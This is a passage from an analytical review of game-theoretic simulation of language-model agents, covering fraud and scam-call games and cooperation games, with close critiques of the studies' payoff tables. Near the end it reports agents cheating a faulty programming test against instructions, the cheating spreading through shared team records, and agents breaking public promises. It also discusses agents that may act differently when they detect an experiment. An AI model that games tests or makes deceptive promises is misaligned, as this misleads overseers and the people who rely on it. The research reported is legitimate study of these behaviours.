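Mayo and colleagues solved nine versions of the game, with three levels of liability and three levels of customer demand for real-time payments. Liability had the larger effect. Without it, the banks set no limits and spent nothing on detection. When they covered half of the losses, they tended either to set a limit or to pay for detection, and they were more likely to do both when they covered all of the losses.

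In equilibrium, raising the banks' liability moves losses from customers to banks and also leads the banks to prevent more fraud. If the banks' strategies were fixed, it would only move the losses. The fraudster uses only real-time payments until banks combine limits with detection, and then starts using standard payments too. An analyst who assumed that the fraudster would always stick to real-time payments would overestimate how much fraud the limits prevent.

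The fraudster also impersonates more people when banks are stricter, because it moves on to another customer whenever a bank catches it. It impersonates at least a third of customers in every equilibrium, and up to 80% in some. But many of these attempts fail, and the banks' measures greatly reduce the fraudster's success rate while blocking few genuine payments.

Mayo and colleagues compared the two protections by starting with banks that had neither a limit nor detection and calculating what one bank would gain by adding either one. In all nine versions, the bank chose to control the limit. The calculation holds everyone else's strategy fixed, so it measures one bank's incentive to adopt a protection, which may differ from the benefit if every bank adopted it.

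The fraudster in this model never has to persuade anyone, but many real frauds depend on tricking a customer into sending the money, which takes a conversation.

### Language models as scammer and baiter

*Game of Phones* simulates scam calls between a scammer and a baiter, who poses as a victim to waste the scammer's time. GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek each produced 100 calls, for a total of 10,247 turns. A call ends after 50 turns, or earlier if the scammer hangs up or obtains all four payment card details.

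On every turn, each side chooses one of ten tactics. The scammer's tactics include urgency, reassurance and hanging up, and the baiter's include delay, counter-questioning and giving false information. Before choosing, each side sees the payoffs from the current call and the 20 most recent ones. A single model chooses the tactics and writes the messages for both sides, and it also extracts the details the baiter has disclosed.

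The scammer's payoff on turn t is

U(t) = 1/(1 − f) + 5(1 − e^(−0.15r)) − 5t/50 + W.

Here f is the fraction of the card details obtained so far, and r is the number of other personal details, such as an address. The first term is 100 when the card details are complete. The bonus W is 100 for complete card details, 15 for hanging up before the last turn and 0 otherwise. The baiter's payoff is −U(t).

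Each entry in the study's payoff table is the average of U(t) over every turn on which a given pair of tactics occurred. The study then finds an equilibrium for each model by linear programming. DeepSeek's equilibrium baiter uses counter-questioning 72% of the time, and GPT-4's gives false information 54% of the time. Mixtral's baiter mixes tactics more widely, using delay 29% of the time and false information 24%.

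The study compares these mixtures with the baiters' actual choices by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

| Model | Scammer wins | Calls with full card details | Average turns | Divergence if tactics were random | Divergence of actual play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 41% | 13% | 42 | 0.503 | 0.102 |
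| GPT-4 | 49% | 11% | 35 | 0.296 | 0.206 |
| Mixtral | 88% | 24% | 29 | 0.222 | 0.158 |

The models were therefore 28.9% to 79.7% closer to equilibrium than random choice. The study concludes that they learned effective tactics from experience and that baiters closer to equilibrium did better, but the table contradicts the second conclusion. Mixtral's baiter was closer to its equilibrium than GPT-4's, yet it lost 88% of its calls, while GPT-4's lost 49%. The study also doesn't define a win, and scammers obtained the full card details in far fewer calls than they won.

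### Problems in the payoff table

By the study's formula, a scammer who hangs up gets 15 for doing so, plus 1 from the first term, minus at most 4.9 for time. Always hanging up therefore guarantees the scammer at least 11.1 whatever the baiter does, so the value of the game can't be lower than that. But the study reports values of 0 for DeepSeek, 0.067 for GPT-4 and 0.978 for Mixtral.

A likely cause is missing data. Each model's table has 100 cells, but Mixtral's scammer left two of its ten tactics unused, and DeepSeek's left one unused. A linear program needs a number in every cell, and the study doesn't explain how it filled the empty ones. If it used zeros, an unused tactic would appear to guarantee the scammer exactly 0, which is the value reported for DeepSeek.

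The equilibria also suggest that some payoff cells contain placeholder values. DeepSeek's equilibrium scammer puts nearly all its probability on one tactic, while the baiter mixes four. The baiter would do this only if all four had the same payoff against that tactic. Exact ties are very unlikely between averages of real turns, but normal between cells that contain the same placeholder.

Other cells may rest on very few turns. GPT-4's scammer used technical jargon on 2.8% of turns, and its baiter used "malicious compliance" (misapplying the scammer's instructions) on 0.9%. If the two sides chose independently, this pair would occur about once in 3,500 turns, while DeepSeek's most common pair would occur about 1,900 times in 4,200.

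To fix this, an analyst could assign tactics at random until every cell has enough data. At 100 turns per cell, each model would need 10,000 turns, about three times as many as the study used. The analyst could then bootstrap whole calls to see how much the equilibrium depends on chance.

### Which tactic gets the credit

Even a full table would have misleading payoffs, because U(t) depends on everything the scammer has obtained so far. Suppose a scammer builds rapport for ten turns and obtains three quarters of the card details on the tenth. The scammer then uses persistence for ten turns and obtains nothing more. If we leave out other personal details, the payoffs are:

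| Tactic | Turns | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build rapport | 1–10 | (Sum of 1 − t/10 for turns 1–9, plus 4 − 1 for turn 10) / 10 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 11–20 | Average of 4 − t/10 | 2.45 |

Persistence appears more than three times as good, although rapport produced the entire effect. The same problem affects the baiter, because any tactic it uses after a disclosure looks worse than one it uses before.

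The study acknowledges that it averages over turns, but argues that this suits its aim of identifying good tactics. However, the averages show which tactics tend to occur when the scammer is ahead, and those tactics may not have caused the lead.

Its explanation of the scammers' wins, which is that they used reassurance, has a similar weakness. Reassurance was common in the calls that scammers won, but DeepSeek's and Mixtral's scammers used it slightly less in those calls than overall (61% of turns compared with 64% for DeepSeek, and 58% compared with 60% for Mixtral). Only GPT-4's scammer used it more in the calls it won, at 26% compared with 22% overall.

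As with other tables of tactics, the solution is to define each strategy as a rule for a whole call, such as "answer questions slowly, then give one false detail every ten turns", and to record the payoff once, when the call ends.

With six such rules per role and 100 calls per pair of rules, the table would take 3,600 calls, twelve times as many as the study simulated. The study estimates that using DeepSeek as the baiter would cost $0.10 to $0.30 per call. The baiter accounts for three of the five model requests on each turn, so if all five were charged at the same rate, the whole table would cost roughly $600 to $1,800.

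### A benchmark built from the same calls

The study calculates each model's equilibrium from 100 calls, then compares play in those same calls with the equilibrium. If counter-questioning happens to do well in a few early calls, the baiter responds to those payoffs by using the tactic more. The same payoffs also go into the payoff table, where they can raise the tactic's probability in the equilibrium. Play and the equilibrium could therefore move closer together even if the baiter had learned nothing useful.

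Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. If the DeepSeek baiter used counter-questioning on every turn, its divergence would be 0.157, compared with 0.503 for random choice and 0.102 for its actual play. That single tactic would therefore account for 86% of the improvement over random choice.

The changes over time were much smaller. GPT-4's divergence fell 13.2% between the first 25 calls and the last 25. DeepSeek's fell 13.9% by the third group of 25 calls, then rose again, while Mixtral's fell 10.4% by the second group, then levelled off. The models probably had most of their preferences from the start.

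A better test would estimate the payoffs from one set of calls and evaluate the baiter on another. It would also include a control group of baiters that see shuffled payoffs. If the control group moved towards the equilibrium just as quickly, the real payoffs would not explain the change. The analyst should also report the baiter's regret, which the divergence does not measure.

The study's other baseline comes from *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025), which simulated scam calls without payoff feedback. DeepSeek's calls averaged 23 turns in that work and 42 in the new study, and the share in which the scammer obtained full card details fell from 49% to 13%. But the new study changed how both the scammer and the baiter choose tactics, so a weaker scammer could produce the same improvement.

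### One model in both roles

Mixtral's 88% could mean that it is a poor baiter, a good scammer or both. The study recommends DeepSeek as a baiter because its scammer won least often, but DeepSeek might just be a poor scammer. It also ranked higher in one role than in the other in the bargaining tournament.

Pairing every scammer model with every baiter model would help separate the scammer's effect on the results from the baiter's. Three models make nine pairings, and the study ran three of them. At 100 calls per pairing, all nine would take 900 calls, and each baiter's average would cover the same three scammers.

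The model that plays both roles also identifies the details the baiter has disclosed. In a manual check of 10% of the calls, this extraction was 94% accurate on average. If one model misses more disclosures than another, its baiter will look better than it is. Using one extraction model for all the calls and reporting its accuracy separately for each baiter would make the comparison fairer.

### What each side wants

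The zero-sum payoffs misrepresent the baiter's aim. The baiter earns at most 5 points for wasting the scammer's time for the full 50 turns, but loses about 200 if the scammer gets a complete set of card details, even though the details are false. Its instructions are to offer false details to keep the scammer interested, but doing so lowers its payoff.

The study describes the zero-sum assumption as a first approximation, and says that modeling scammers who work on several targets at once would require a general-sum game. However, giving out false card details doesn't harm the baiter even if the scammer has only one target.

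The paper also says that the scammer's payoffs had to be designed by hand, because data on real scammers' decisions could not be obtained for ethical and legal reasons. As partial support for the payoff formula, it cites the finding that simulated scammers mostly hung up when their expected payoff was negative. But those scammers could see payoffs calculated from the formula, so their behaviour is weak evidence about real scammers.

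The hang-up figures are also inconsistent. The study reports that GPT-4's scammer hung up on fewer than 0.1% of its 3,500 turns, or at most three times. It obtained full card details in 11 calls, so at least 86 of the 100 calls must have lasted all 50 turns. The average would then be at least 43 turns per call, but the study reports 35.

In a general-sum version, the baiter's payoff would be the amount of the scammer's time it wastes, minus the cost of running the model. The scammer would earn money only from genuine card details, and each turn would reduce its payoff. It would have a reason to stay on the line only if some of the simulated calls reached victims rather than baiters and it did not know which. The study does not model this uncertainty.

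Suppose genuine card details are worth 100 to the scammer and each turn reduces the scammer's payoff by 1. Ten more turns are then worthwhile only if the chance of obtaining genuine details is above 10%. Adding more baiters lowers that chance, so scammers would hang up sooner, including on real victims. An analyst could estimate how many victims this would protect by solving the game with different proportions of baiters, much as the spoofing study compared markets with and without a manipulator. According to the scam-baiting study, tests against human scammers would also make its results more realistic.

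## What an equilibrium says about how the agents behave

Suppose an analyst solves the buyer and seller game and finds an equilibrium in which buyers verify three times in five and sellers overstate once in five. The payoff table doesn't show that buyers and sellers in a real market would behave this way, or that the agents think about what the other side will do.

### From the payoff table to the real situation

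The result starts out as a fact about the empirical game. To apply it to the underlying game, the analyst has to rule out a different error at each step:

| Step | Possible error | Evidence against the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical game to restricted game | Too few runs | Sampling bounds on regret |
| Restricted game to base game | The table lacks a better strategy | Searches for best responses that find little to gain |
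| Base game to underlying game | The simulator leaves something out or gets it wrong | Comparisons with the real situation |

More runs help only with the first step, as the buyer's missing warranty showed. For the second step, Wellman and colleagues point out that theory usually doesn't strongly link a restricted game's solutions to those of its base game, so confidence in that step has to come from experiments.

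For the third step, suppose that real buyers, unlike those in the simulator, leave a bad review when a seller fools them, and that each review costs the seller 4 in later sales. In the real market, overstating to a trusting buyer then earns 1 instead of 5, and honesty, which earns 2, is always better. The seller's regret at the computed equilibrium is 0.32, and the only equilibrium of the real market is for buyers to trust and sellers to be honest. A longer search in the simulator would not reveal this.

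Users of a simulator can test it directly if they also have records of real play. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) report entering a rule-based program in GLEE, an online competition in which programs bargain with people, language models and the organisers' own agents. To test changes to the program, they built a simulator that replays logged games and uses a statistical model to predict which new offers each opponent would have accepted.

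The simulator reproduced the logged results almost exactly when it replayed the program's final rules. This was an easy test, because the logs already fixed 99.9% of the opponents' decisions. A harder test used a modified version of the program that opened with an even split and had also played live. In live play, the modified version averaged 188 fewer rating points per game than the original, with a margin of error of 60. In the simulator, the difference was 379 points in one period and 356 in another. The simulator therefore ranked the two versions correctly but roughly doubled the difference between them.

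### Three separate claims

Even with a perfect simulator, a reader could take an equilibrium to mean any of three things:

- No strategy in the table would earn a player more.
- The agents will end up playing the equilibrium.
- The agents reason strategically, which means that they work out what the others will do and respond to it.

Low regret means only that no strategy in the table would earn more. A game from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can play an equilibrium without strategic reasoning. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it all with probability p.

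It is always an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing, because one player can't reach the target alone. There are also equilibria in which the pool reaches exactly 120. A player who has contributed x then keeps 40 − x. The best alternative is to contribute nothing, which makes the group miss the target and leaves the player with 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if x is at most 40p. If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, this holds when p is at least 1/2.

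At a risk of 90%, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed 20, which is an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. They did the same at a risk of zero, where contributing only wastes money. A rule of "put in 2 every round" explains both results. Someone who saw only the games at 90% could not tell this rule from careful reasoning.

Agents may also avoid an equilibrium or leave it. In the diner's dilemma from *When Agents Lie*, ordering the expensive dish always earns a diner 3.80 more than ordering the cheap one. Groups of five GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive dish, which is the equilibrium, and earned 2.00 each. Groups of five Llama agents nearly always ordered the cheap dish and earned 2.99 each.

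In a second game, each of five agents could put up to five tokens into a pool that returned 1.5 times its contents, split equally. The equilibrium of a single round is to contribute nothing. The Claude agents began by contributing nothing, but their payoffs imply that by the tenth round they were contributing about two tokens each. The GPT agents' contributions rose to about one token each in the second round and then fell back to almost nothing. The single-round equilibrium therefore predicted where the GPT agents would end up, but not the Claude agents. The Claude agents weren't necessarily making a mistake, because contributing can be sensible when the game is repeated.

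Selection doesn't always lead to an equilibrium either. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy models that earn more. Members of a group all face the same risk, so those who contribute less earn more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, the groups that emerged reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents also competed with agents outside their group, the same payoff data led selection to favour Gemini at moderate and high risk.

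None of this makes a payoff table wrong. A model that follows a fixed rule is a valid strategy, and a company choosing between models needs to know only each one's payoff. The player in such a table is the company, so the company, not the model, has to respond to incentives.

### Explanations and the tests that separate them

Suppose a language-model seller overstates one time in five, exactly as the equilibrium predicts. Several explanations fit, but they predict different results when the analyst changes something:

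| Why the seller overstates 1/5 of the time | Verifying costs half as much | New wording, same game | All buyers start to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calculates the equilibrium | Falls to 1/10 | No change | No change |
| It responds to buyers' past choices | Changes only if buyers do | No change | Falls to 0 |
| It has a fixed habit | No change | No change | No change |
| It follows a cue in the prompt | No change | Changes | No change |
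| It copies other sellers | Changes only if they do | No change | Changes only if they do |

Real agents may combine several of these. The analyst should also check that the agents, rather than the software, produced the pattern. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists the errors in an earlier release of its benchmark. The software recorded default values as choices when it couldn't read a reply, one game had the wrong equilibrium as its target, and a stray zero in the analysis created a false finding about the effect of wording.

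### Changing the payoffs

Changing the risk in the catastrophe game changes what a player should do. Huynh and colleagues tested five models in groups of six copies. They used a standard prompt, which never said what the player should aim for, and a version with neutral wording that said only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player:

| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Standard prompt, 10% and 90% risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
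|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 at 10%, 20 at 90% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Extreme caution might explain contributing at 10% risk, but not at zero risk. Concern for the others can't explain contributing at zero risk either, because the money then helps nobody. Once the prompt stated the goal, most models stopped contributing at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at 10% risk to contributing a full share at 90%. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90%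 risk and in none at 10%.

The models answered direct questions about the game better than they played it. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked them whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target paid more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. Their contributions stayed almost the same, so asking an agent about the game is a poor substitute for observing how it plays.

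Agents can also respond to payoffs in ways that an equilibrium doesn't predict. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* tested an older set of models in a game where three players each keep 10 or put it into a pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared equally among the players. A contributor gets back 3.67 of their own 10 at the lowest factor and 9.67 at the highest, so in the equilibrium of a single round, everyone keeps the money at all three factors. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more at higher factors. They were responding to the smaller loss from contributing or to the larger benefit for the group.

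In the study's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, multiplying every payoff by 0.1 or 10 left the equilibrium unchanged but changed how some models behaved. GPT-4o defected more when the numbers were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. The payoffs were penalties, and the study suggests that Claude misread the smallest ones in Vietnamese and tried to maximise them.

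A model may have memorized the textbook solution to a famous game, so it helps to use payoffs that can't have been in its training data. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained a model on randomly generated payoff tables with two or three strategies per player. Training on solved examples raised its success rate on new tables with five to seven strategies from 2% to 61%, which memorization of particular games can't explain.

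### Swapping the roles

In equilibrium, changing one role's payoffs changes the other role's behaviour, as the fine on sellers did. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this by having six models play both roles of a simple game. Here it is in dollars, with the row player's prize first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
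| **Row plays bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The row player wants to match (top with left, bottom with right), and the column player wants to avoid a match. In equilibrium, the row player chooses top half the time, and the column player chooses left only 1/8 of the time. If the row player's payoff of 80 were 20 instead, the row player would still choose top half the time, but the column player would choose left half the time.

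The models did the opposite in the row role. With reasoning switched on, all six chose top in at least 95% of their replies when the large prize was eight times the base prize, close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found with people in 2001. In the column role, most models chose left less often when the row player's prize doubled from 20 to 40, but hardly changed when it doubled again. The models' choices clearly depended on the payoffs. They favored the large prize in the row role and partly adjusted for this in the column role, which resembles ordinary human play more than equilibrium play.

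A column player who knew that the row player chose top 96% of the time could always play right and earn $19.60 on average, compared with $15 in equilibrium. The row player would then average $10.40 instead of $18.75.

### Rewording the prompt

When the large prize was only twice the base prize, the models in the row role chose top about half the time, as the equilibrium predicts. But Foster listed top first in half of the prompts and bottom first in the other half. The three commercial models chose whichever action came first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, and the three open models did so almost every time. The average of one half came from splitting the prompts evenly between the two orders, and an opponent who knew the order could have predicted nearly every choice. An analyst who used only one order would have concluded that the models almost always played top, or almost always played bottom,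 depending on which was listed first.

Foster also told models to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, in a task with no opponent. No model did this reliably without a random-number tool. The tool brought them much closer to the stated probabilities, although an opponent could still exploit most of them in the game itself. A company that wants to play a mixed equilibrium should therefore make the random draw outside the model and tell the model which strategy to use.

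Other parts of the prompt also affect how agents play. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) reports that the story around a game and the prompt's format both have effects, and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites work in which a new story changed a model's strategy even though the payoffs were identical. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, contributions to the pool usually fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

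Rewording the prompt doesn't always change play. When Huynh and colleagues removed the two phrases that hinted at an equal split, no model contributed less, and Qwen and Grok contributed more. Most of the models seem to have calculated the equal split from the target, the number of players and the number of rounds.

### Introducing a new opponent

Many strategies look the same against a cooperative partner. If two agents cooperate for ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each might be always cooperating, copying the other's last move (tit-for-tat), or repeating its own last move after a good result and switching after a bad one ("win-stay, lose-shift"). A partner that defects once and then cooperates again would distinguish these strategies. An agent that always cooperates would not respond to the defection, tit-for-tat would defect once and then cooperate again, and win-stay, lose-shift would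 keep defecting because defecting against a cooperator gives it a high payoff.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trained a program to label the models' play with strategies like these, and had to allow more than one label when a sequence of choices fitted several strategies. A correct label describes the choices but doesn't explain what produced them. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model matches the overall frequency of each action, recognises a strategy, and follows its rule.

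In the catastrophe game, Huynh and colleagues placed one model beside five scripted partners. The best response was to contribute nothing both when the partners always contributed nothing, because the target was then out of reach, and when they always contributed 4, because they then reached it without the model. No model consistently contributed nothing in these cases. Across 1,000 games with four kinds of partner, the models played perfectly in 186, and in all of these the best response was the equal share that they tended to contribute anyway.

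An agent doesn't know at first that its partners follow a script, so early contributions may be a reasonable way to learn about them. Contributions after the result is certain are harder to justify. Claude, Gemini and GPT almost stopped contributing at that point. With partners who never contributed, Qwen contributed another 12.1 units on average after that point, and Grok another 11.1. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these late contributions.

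The models did respond to their partners, though. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player who always chose the best response, the risk would have explained half of the variation.

A model can also have a weakness that appears only when it plays with other models. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and an exact equal split leaves no margin for a missed contribution. Similarly, the Llama agents in *When Agents Lie* did well together, but a single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged at most 0.82 in the diner's dilemma. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced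 that they would, and the GPT agents then ordered the expensive one.

Some evidence suggests that the agents really do adapt. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that its models were reasoning, partly because their written explanations described patterns in their opponents' play. The models finished in the middle or near the front of Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against classic strategies. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models did better than other models when the best move was obvious, but struggled to adapt to opponents.

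Written explanations are weak evidence in any case. In the diner's dilemma, GPT and Llama agents both broke more than 96% of their public promises, and they had nearly always written in their private plans that they would. GPT promised to order the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama promised the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and it is hard to see what it gained from this. *When Agents Lie* warns that a private plan is itself generated text and may not show how the model reached its decision.

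### Playing the equilibrium or playing the opponents

The equilibrium strategy may earn less than another strategy when opponents don't play the equilibrium. If real sellers overstated only 5% of the time, a buyer who always trusted them would earn 3.70, while one who followed the equilibrium and verified 60% of the time would earn 3.25. The equilibrium buyer would earn 0.45 less but would be protected against a change in the sellers' behaviour.

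Srivastava and Aqlan measured this kind of loss in GLEE's bargaining games. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pot, and the pot loses value for each player with every round of delay. Let δₘ be the share of its value that the pot keeps for the proposer after each round, and δₒ the share that it keeps for the opponent. If there is no fixed end, the equilibrium gives the proposer

(1 − δₒ) / (1 − δₘδₒ)

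of the pot. A proposer with δₘ = 0.95 should therefore offer a player with δₒ = 0.8 about 17%, and should offer a perfectly patient player (δₒ = 1) everything. The opponents in the competition were less extreme. By Srivastava and Aqlan's estimates, a typical AI opponent in a game with a known end would accept about 28% in the first case and just over half in the second. The equilibrium offers too little to impatient opponents and far too much to patient ones.

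Their program used equilibrium calculations partly to decide which offers to accept, but based its demands mainly on what other players had earned in the same position. In the replays, a version that relied on the equilibrium alone scored about 2,000 points lower per game. Much of this loss depends on the simulator's model of the opponents. In replays where the logs determined every opponent's decision, the loss was 418 to 678 points, depending on the period. GLEE scores each payoff by the percentage of comparable results that it beats, so this is a loss of about five to eight percentage points. A version that insisted on even splits lost about as much, 443 to 603 points.

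The scoring system is part of the explanation, because converting money into percentiles can change the equilibrium. The program's targets also go out of date as the pool of opponents changes, so a best response to last month's players may do badly against the current ones.

### When the same model behaves differently

A change of setting can alter an agent's behaviour even if the model and its basic instructions stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), language-model agents solved programming problems that each contained one faulty test. A correct program always failed that test, and the instructions forbade tricks to get past it. GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

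Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' programs. Of those that saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

One sentence explaining that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats in the record, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Of the agents who had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a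 fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

An analyst who tested these agents alone would probably call their strategy "honest" and fill in the payoff table accordingly. Formally, their strategy never changed, because a strategy covers every history an agent might see. The analyst had not simulated the histories that led to cheating. If 10% of the agents in a real system saw an accepted cheat and the rest saw only honest work, Vaid's figures imply that 13% would cheat. If half saw one, 49% would. A simulator without a shared record can't show this increase.

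Providers also change the models themselves. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures*, strategic scores rose between some versions of a model and fell between others, so a newer version isn't necessarily a better player. Two of the seven models in the benchmark are already retired. After an update, the analyst can first rerun the simulations for the pairs that determine the equilibrium's regret, which are often a small part of the table. If those payoffs have changed, the rest of the table needs new runs too.

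Finally, agents may behave differently because they can tell that they are in an experiment. Foster begins the prompt by telling the model that it is taking part in a decision-making study, and nobody pays out the prizes. Huynh and colleagues name the type of game in their standard prompt. When they removed that name and words such as "disaster", average contributions at 10% and 90% risk stayed almost unchanged for every model except Grok. Neither study compared how agents behaved in its games with how the same agents behave in ordinary work. An analyst could do this by building the same payoffs into a realistic task, or by checking the simulated choices against records of real transactions.

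### What the method does well

Many of these objections apply to using equilibrium to forecast behavior or as evidence that agents reason, and much useful work does neither. Finding a profitable deviation requires only accurate payoffs for the old strategy and the new one. The analyst doesn't need to know how the agents make their choices or include every strategy in the table, since adding a strategy can't make an existing deviation less profitable. In the pricing study with GPT-5 mini, for example, a firm could switch to a more profitable prompt without knowing why it works.

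The method can also compare rules. Wellman and colleagues describe a study by Vorobeychik and colleagues (2006) of the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game, where agents had been buying far too many supplies. The study solved the game at a range of storage costs to see whether higher costs would stop this. Higher costs reduced the buying, but no reasonable cost reduced it enough. Every version of the game used the same simulator and strategies, so some errors would affect all versions equally and cancel out in the comparison. An error that matters more under one rule than another would not cancel, so the organisers could still have been misled if the simulator modelled storage incorrectly.

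Mathematical models and simulations without game theory also rest on assumptions. In an EGTA study, researchers have to write their assumptions down as a list of strategies, a payoff formula and a simulator, and other researchers can change any of these and solve the game again. For example, readers can find the error in the scam-call study's game values because the payoff formula is published.
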